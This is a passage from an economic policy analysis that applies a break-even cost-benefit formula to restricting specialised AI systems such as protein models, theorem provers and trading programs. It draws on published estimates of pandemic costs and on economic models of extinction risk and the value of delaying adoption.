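On the left, p is the yearly probability that the system causes a catastrophe that would not have happened without it, e is the share of such catastrophes that the restriction prevents, and L is the loss from one such catastrophe. On the right, V is the system's yearly value, s is the substitution share, and C is the yearly cost of enforcement, such as inspectors' pay.

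The probability is usually the least certain of these numbers, so it helps to ask how high it must be for the restriction to pay:

break-even probability = (V × (1 − s) + C) ÷ (e × L)

Someone who accepts the other inputs should support the restriction if they think the true probability is higher than this, and oppose it if they think it is lower.

### A ban and managed access for protein models

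Every input in this example is illustrative. Take V as £1.7bn, the amount that users of EMBL-EBI's free databases would pay each year to keep them, according to Frontier Economics. Suppose that a ban on protein models destroys this value but users recover half of it by other means, that the ban prevents a tenth of the catastrophes, that each would cost £10 trillion, and that enforcement is free:

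(£1.7bn × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × £10 trillion) = 0.00085, or about 1 in 1,200 a year

If V is £6.3bn instead, the same consultants' estimate of the returns on research, the ban breaks even at about 1 in 320.

Managed access would let most of the work continue. Suppose it costs 2% of £1.7bn, or £34 million a year, and prevents 5% of the catastrophes:

£34 million ÷ (0.05 × £10 trillion) = 0.000068, or about 1 in 15,000 a year

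Managed access gives half the protection of the ban for 4% of the cost. A ban should therefore have to be better than both managed access and no restriction.

| Yearly probability of a catastrophe | Net benefit of a ban | Net benefit of managed access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | −£800 million | −£9 million |
| 1 in 5,000 | −£650 million | £66 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | £150 million | £466 million |
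| 1 in 500 | £1,150 million | £966 million |

At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the ban is better than no restriction, but managed access is three times better than the ban. The ban is the best of the three options only when the probability exceeds about 1 in 610.

### How far to trust the inputs

The two values of V are stand-ins, because nobody has published a value for protein models. They cover about 30 databases, most of which, including UniProt, would stay open if a government banned structure predictors. But they leave out researchers who run prediction programs on their own computers and companies with private models. Using the rough range of $94 million to $940 million a year for AlphaFold 2's effect on research (at $1.30 to the pound) would put the ban's break-even point between about 1 in 28,000 and 1 in 2,800.

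Halving V to account for substitutes may also favour the ban too much, because the amounts users said they would pay already reflect the alternatives they knew about. Without the halving, the ban breaks even at about 1 in 590 for the lower value of V and 1 in 160 for the higher.

The 10% prevention rate is probably too high for a ban on structure predictors alone, because they do not design anything and people around the world already have copies of AlphaFold 2. If the ban prevented only 1% of the catastrophes, it would break even at about 1 in 120.

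Enforcement also costs money. Hosting and checking all 1,131 tools in the RAND Europe team's search, at an assumed $200,000 each, would add about £174 million a year to the cost of managed access. This would raise its break-even point from 1 in 15,000 to about 1 in 2,400. Covering only the 13 tools of highest concern would barely change it.

### What a pandemic costs

Covid-19 gives the best-documented figures for L. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, collected estimates of three kinds of loss:

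- Lost output: $13.8 trillion by 2024, compared with forecasts from before the pandemic.
- Lost schooling: at least $10 trillion in pupils' future earnings.
- Deaths: 21.3 million, which at $1.3 million a life comes to about $28 trillion.

These costs add up to about $51 trillion, or £40 trillion. The £10 trillion in the example is only a quarter of what Covid cost, and is close to the value of the lost output alone.

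The death toll is uncertain. Glennerster and colleagues also cite a range of 7 to 13 million. A later chapter by Glennerster, Che and colleagues in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* gives 27 million. The total falls to about $33 trillion with 7 million deaths and rises to about $59 trillion with 27 million.

The value assigned to a life matters more. The $1.3 million is a world average of what people will give up to reduce their risk of dying, and it is low because most people are poor. The same source puts the American figure at $7.2 million, which would raise the cost of the deaths to $153 trillion. The higher American figure helps explain how *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (Cutler and Summers, 2020) could put the pandemic's cost at $16 trillion for the United States alone. About $7.6 trillion of that was lost output, according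 to the paper's appendix.

Glennerster and colleagues also estimate that the world can expect to lose $712 billion a year to pandemics. That figure includes pandemics from every cause, such as influenza, so it would overstate the harm from a protein model. The team's estimate of how often pandemics occur is more useful as a rough check. From the record of epidemics since 1600 and their frequency in the last 20 years, the team estimates that a pandemic at least as bad as Covid occurs about once in 105 years. Other researchers cited in the later chapter expect about three a century. With L at £40 trillion, the ban breaks even at an added risk of about 1 in 4,700 a year, so it would cover its cost if protein models raised the frequency of Covid-sized pandemics by about 2% over the team's estimate.

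Governments can also reduce the loss, L. The team calculates that spending $60 billion in advance on vaccine factories and supplies, plus $5 billion a year, would more than halve the time needed to vaccinate 70% of the world. Faster vaccination would help against any pandemic for which a vaccine works, whatever its cause. If it cut L by a fifth, the break-even probability for every restriction on the models would rise by a quarter.

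### Matching the probability to the loss

It is easy to make the mistake of multiplying the probability of one kind of event by the loss from another. The forecasters who answered again after the Boston laboratory trial gave a median probability of 0.2% a year for a human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Most such outbreaks would be far smaller than Covid, so multiplying 0.2% by the £40 trillion loss from Covid would overstate the danger.

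Suppose again, purely for illustration, that biological AI models account for a tenth of those outbreaks, or 1 in 5,000 a year. Suppose also that nine in ten of them cost £1 trillion and the tenth costs £40 trillion. The average loss is £4.9 trillion, and the expected harm is

£4.9 trillion ÷ 5,000 = £980 million a year

A ban that prevents a tenth of this loss saves £98 million and costs £850 million. Managed access that prevents a twentieth saves £49 million and costs £34 million. The case against the ban survives fairly large errors, since the danger would have to be almost nine times as great for the ban to break even. The case for managed access is much less secure, because if the models account for a twentieth of the outbreaks instead of a tenth, the savings fall to about £25 million, which is less than the cost.

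These figures are for all protein models combined. A rule that exempted structure predictors and checked only the users of a few high-risk design models would hold back much less research and might prevent nearly as much harm.

### Theorem provers and speed trading

A rule that covers only specialised theorem provers would barely hinder mathematicians or attackers, because both could switch to general-purpose models. Enforcement costs alone would then outweigh the rule's benefit.

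The left side could even be negative if the rule slowed software verification and the delay did more harm than attackers' use of the provers. The rule would then not be worth adopting at any value of p, even if it cost nothing to enforce.

The race among speed traders to exploit out-of-date prices probably has negative social value, so ending it would be a benefit in itself. A rule that did this without disturbing other trading would be worth having even if it never prevented a crash, as long as it saved more than it cost to run.

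The result changes if the rule also stops useful trading. A ban on all automated trading would end automated market making, which is valuable, so the ban could be justified only if it greatly reduced the risk of crashes that do lasting damage.

### Lives saved by faster medicine

The values of V used so far do not directly count patients whom a new medicine would save. Suppose protein models saved 10,000 lives a year by making medicines available sooner. At $1.3 million a life, this benefit would be worth £10 billion, about six times the £1.7 billion that users said they would pay. If a ban destroyed half of the combined value, the ban's break-even probability would rise from 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 170.

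There is no evidence yet that AlphaFold 2 has produced a new medicine, so the 10,000 lives are a guess about the future. But the calculation shows that a modest medical benefit could outweigh everything the surveys measured. Anyone who counts the deaths in a possible epidemic should also count the deaths that delaying a drug would cause, and value both at the same rate.

### When the loss could be everyone

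In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The 1% is a hypothetical figure he uses to show how the trade-off works.

He starts from the value that Americans place on a year of life, about $250,000, or six times an average person's yearly consumption. A 1% risk of losing that year therefore costs 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so using the AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to further consumption, and they should stop using the AI when it is worth ten times their yearly consumption. If the yearly risk were 2%, the initial cost would be 12%, and they should never start using the AI.

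How soon people should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer, which economists represent with a number called γ. If γ is 1, people should continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

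In a second model, the extinction risk comes once, when people adopt the AI. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking if growth rises from 2% to 10%:

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The values in the last column are much higher because longer lives do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1% if γ is 2, or 2.6% if γ is 3.

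The figures in the table do not apply to AlphaFold 2 or a trading program, because neither will raise growth to 10% a year or halve the death rate. The basic rule still applies to small gains, and is simpler for them because people don't become rich enough for γ to matter. On his American figures, the largest acceptable extinction risk from a tool is one-sixth of the permanent percentage gain in consumption it brings. If a protein model raised everyone's consumption permanently by 0.01%, the largest acceptable risk would be about 1 in 60,000, before counting any lives it saved.

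The break-even formula gives a similarly low threshold for extinction risk. Eight billion lives at $1.3 million each come to about £8,000 trillion. With this value for L and the same costs as before, a ban on protein models breaks even at about 1 in 940,000 a year and managed access at about 1 in 12 million. Placing a value on future generations, which these figures omit, would lower the thresholds further. A risk of 1 in a million would roughly justify the ban and a risk of 1 in 10 million would not, but no forecast can distinguish between them.

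Many people think extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that this goes against many people's instincts. Estimates of ordinary pandemic losses leave out the extreme cases. Glennerster and colleagues cap the severity of a pandemic at the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu, and removing the cap more than doubles the expected yearly loss, to about $1.5 trillion.

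The risk of extinction belongs in this comparison only if the specialised system could plausibly contribute to it. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones's two worst cases are a virus engineered with AI in the wrong hands and a superintelligence that wipes people out. A model that designs viral genomes could conceivably contribute to the first. A structure predictor could contribute to it much less directly, and a credit-scoring model has no obvious connection to either.

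*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified in most of the cases it considers. That budget is for the risk from advanced AI as a whole, so a restriction on one protein model should be credited only with the part of that risk it removes.

### Releases that nobody can undo

The break-even formula treats each year separately. A government can restrict a model one year and free it the next, but a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Waiting therefore has a value of its own if the developer can learn something in the meantime that would change the decision.

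Suppose a new biological model would produce £100 million of value a year for ten years. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it would also do £200 million of expected harm a year. A year of testing would settle the question. Ignoring discounting and the cost of the tests, the developer has three choices:

- Publish the weights now. The value is £1,000 million and the expected harm is 10% of £2,000 million, which leaves £800 million.
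- Keep the model private for a year and publish it only if it is safe. There is a 90% chance of nine years' value, which is worth £810 million.
- Let people use the model on the developer's computers during the test year, then publish it only if it is safe. If users get 80% of the value that year, and the restriction prevents none of the harm, the first year adds £80 million − £20 million, for a total of £870 million.

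Hosting is better because researchers lose little and the developer can still withdraw the model. If the chance of danger were only 2%, publishing at once would be slightly better, at £960 million against £958 million. If the weights are already public, as with AlphaFold 2, the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

### Waiting to learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. Each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster, after which some industries cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so more industries should adopt the new technology.

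In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the industries using the technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times what an industry produces. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster would lower the chance that one is coming from 20% to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

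A better technology should spread more slowly only when the damage it does in an industry exceeds what it produces there. Its harm grows with its abilities, while faster growth puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of that benefit. When the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

This result should not be applied to specialised systems. A protein model does not raise the growth rate of every industry. If a better model will replace it in a few years, delaying it by two years may remove much of its value.

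Two other findings transfer better. The first is that private firms adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Someone who publishes a model's weights for free bears hardly any of it. The second is that regulators can improve on an unregulated market by letting low-risk industries adopt freely and making the most dangerous ones wait until the risk has fallen, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox. In biology, this would mean leaving structure predictors open and delaying the release of models that can design human viruses. Regulators would need only a rough idea of which uses are most dangerous.

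The model applies least well to biology in its account of how people learn about danger. A year without disaster is informative if a dangerous technology would cause one within a couple of decades, but it provides almost no evidence about a danger of 1 in 1,000 a year. Someone who thinks a biological AI model is equally likely to carry that danger or none at all should lower the probability that it is dangerous only from 50% to 49.75% after ten years without an attack. A pause in releasing such models would therefore achieve little unless researchers used it for tests, such as repeating the Boston trial with newer systems or training a model with and without data on how viruses behave.

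Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* shows that the case for delay weakens when regulators learn about harms by watching people use the technology, because earlier use generally reveals problems earlier. This argument applies well to trading rules, since a regulator can reverse a trial on a few hundred shares, but poorly to pandemics, where the first clear evidence of harm from real use could be an outbreak.

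Acemoglu and Lensman also leave out choices about how people use a technology. They note that faster adoption can become the better policy if regulation prevents misuse. Compulsory DNA screening is an example of such regulation.
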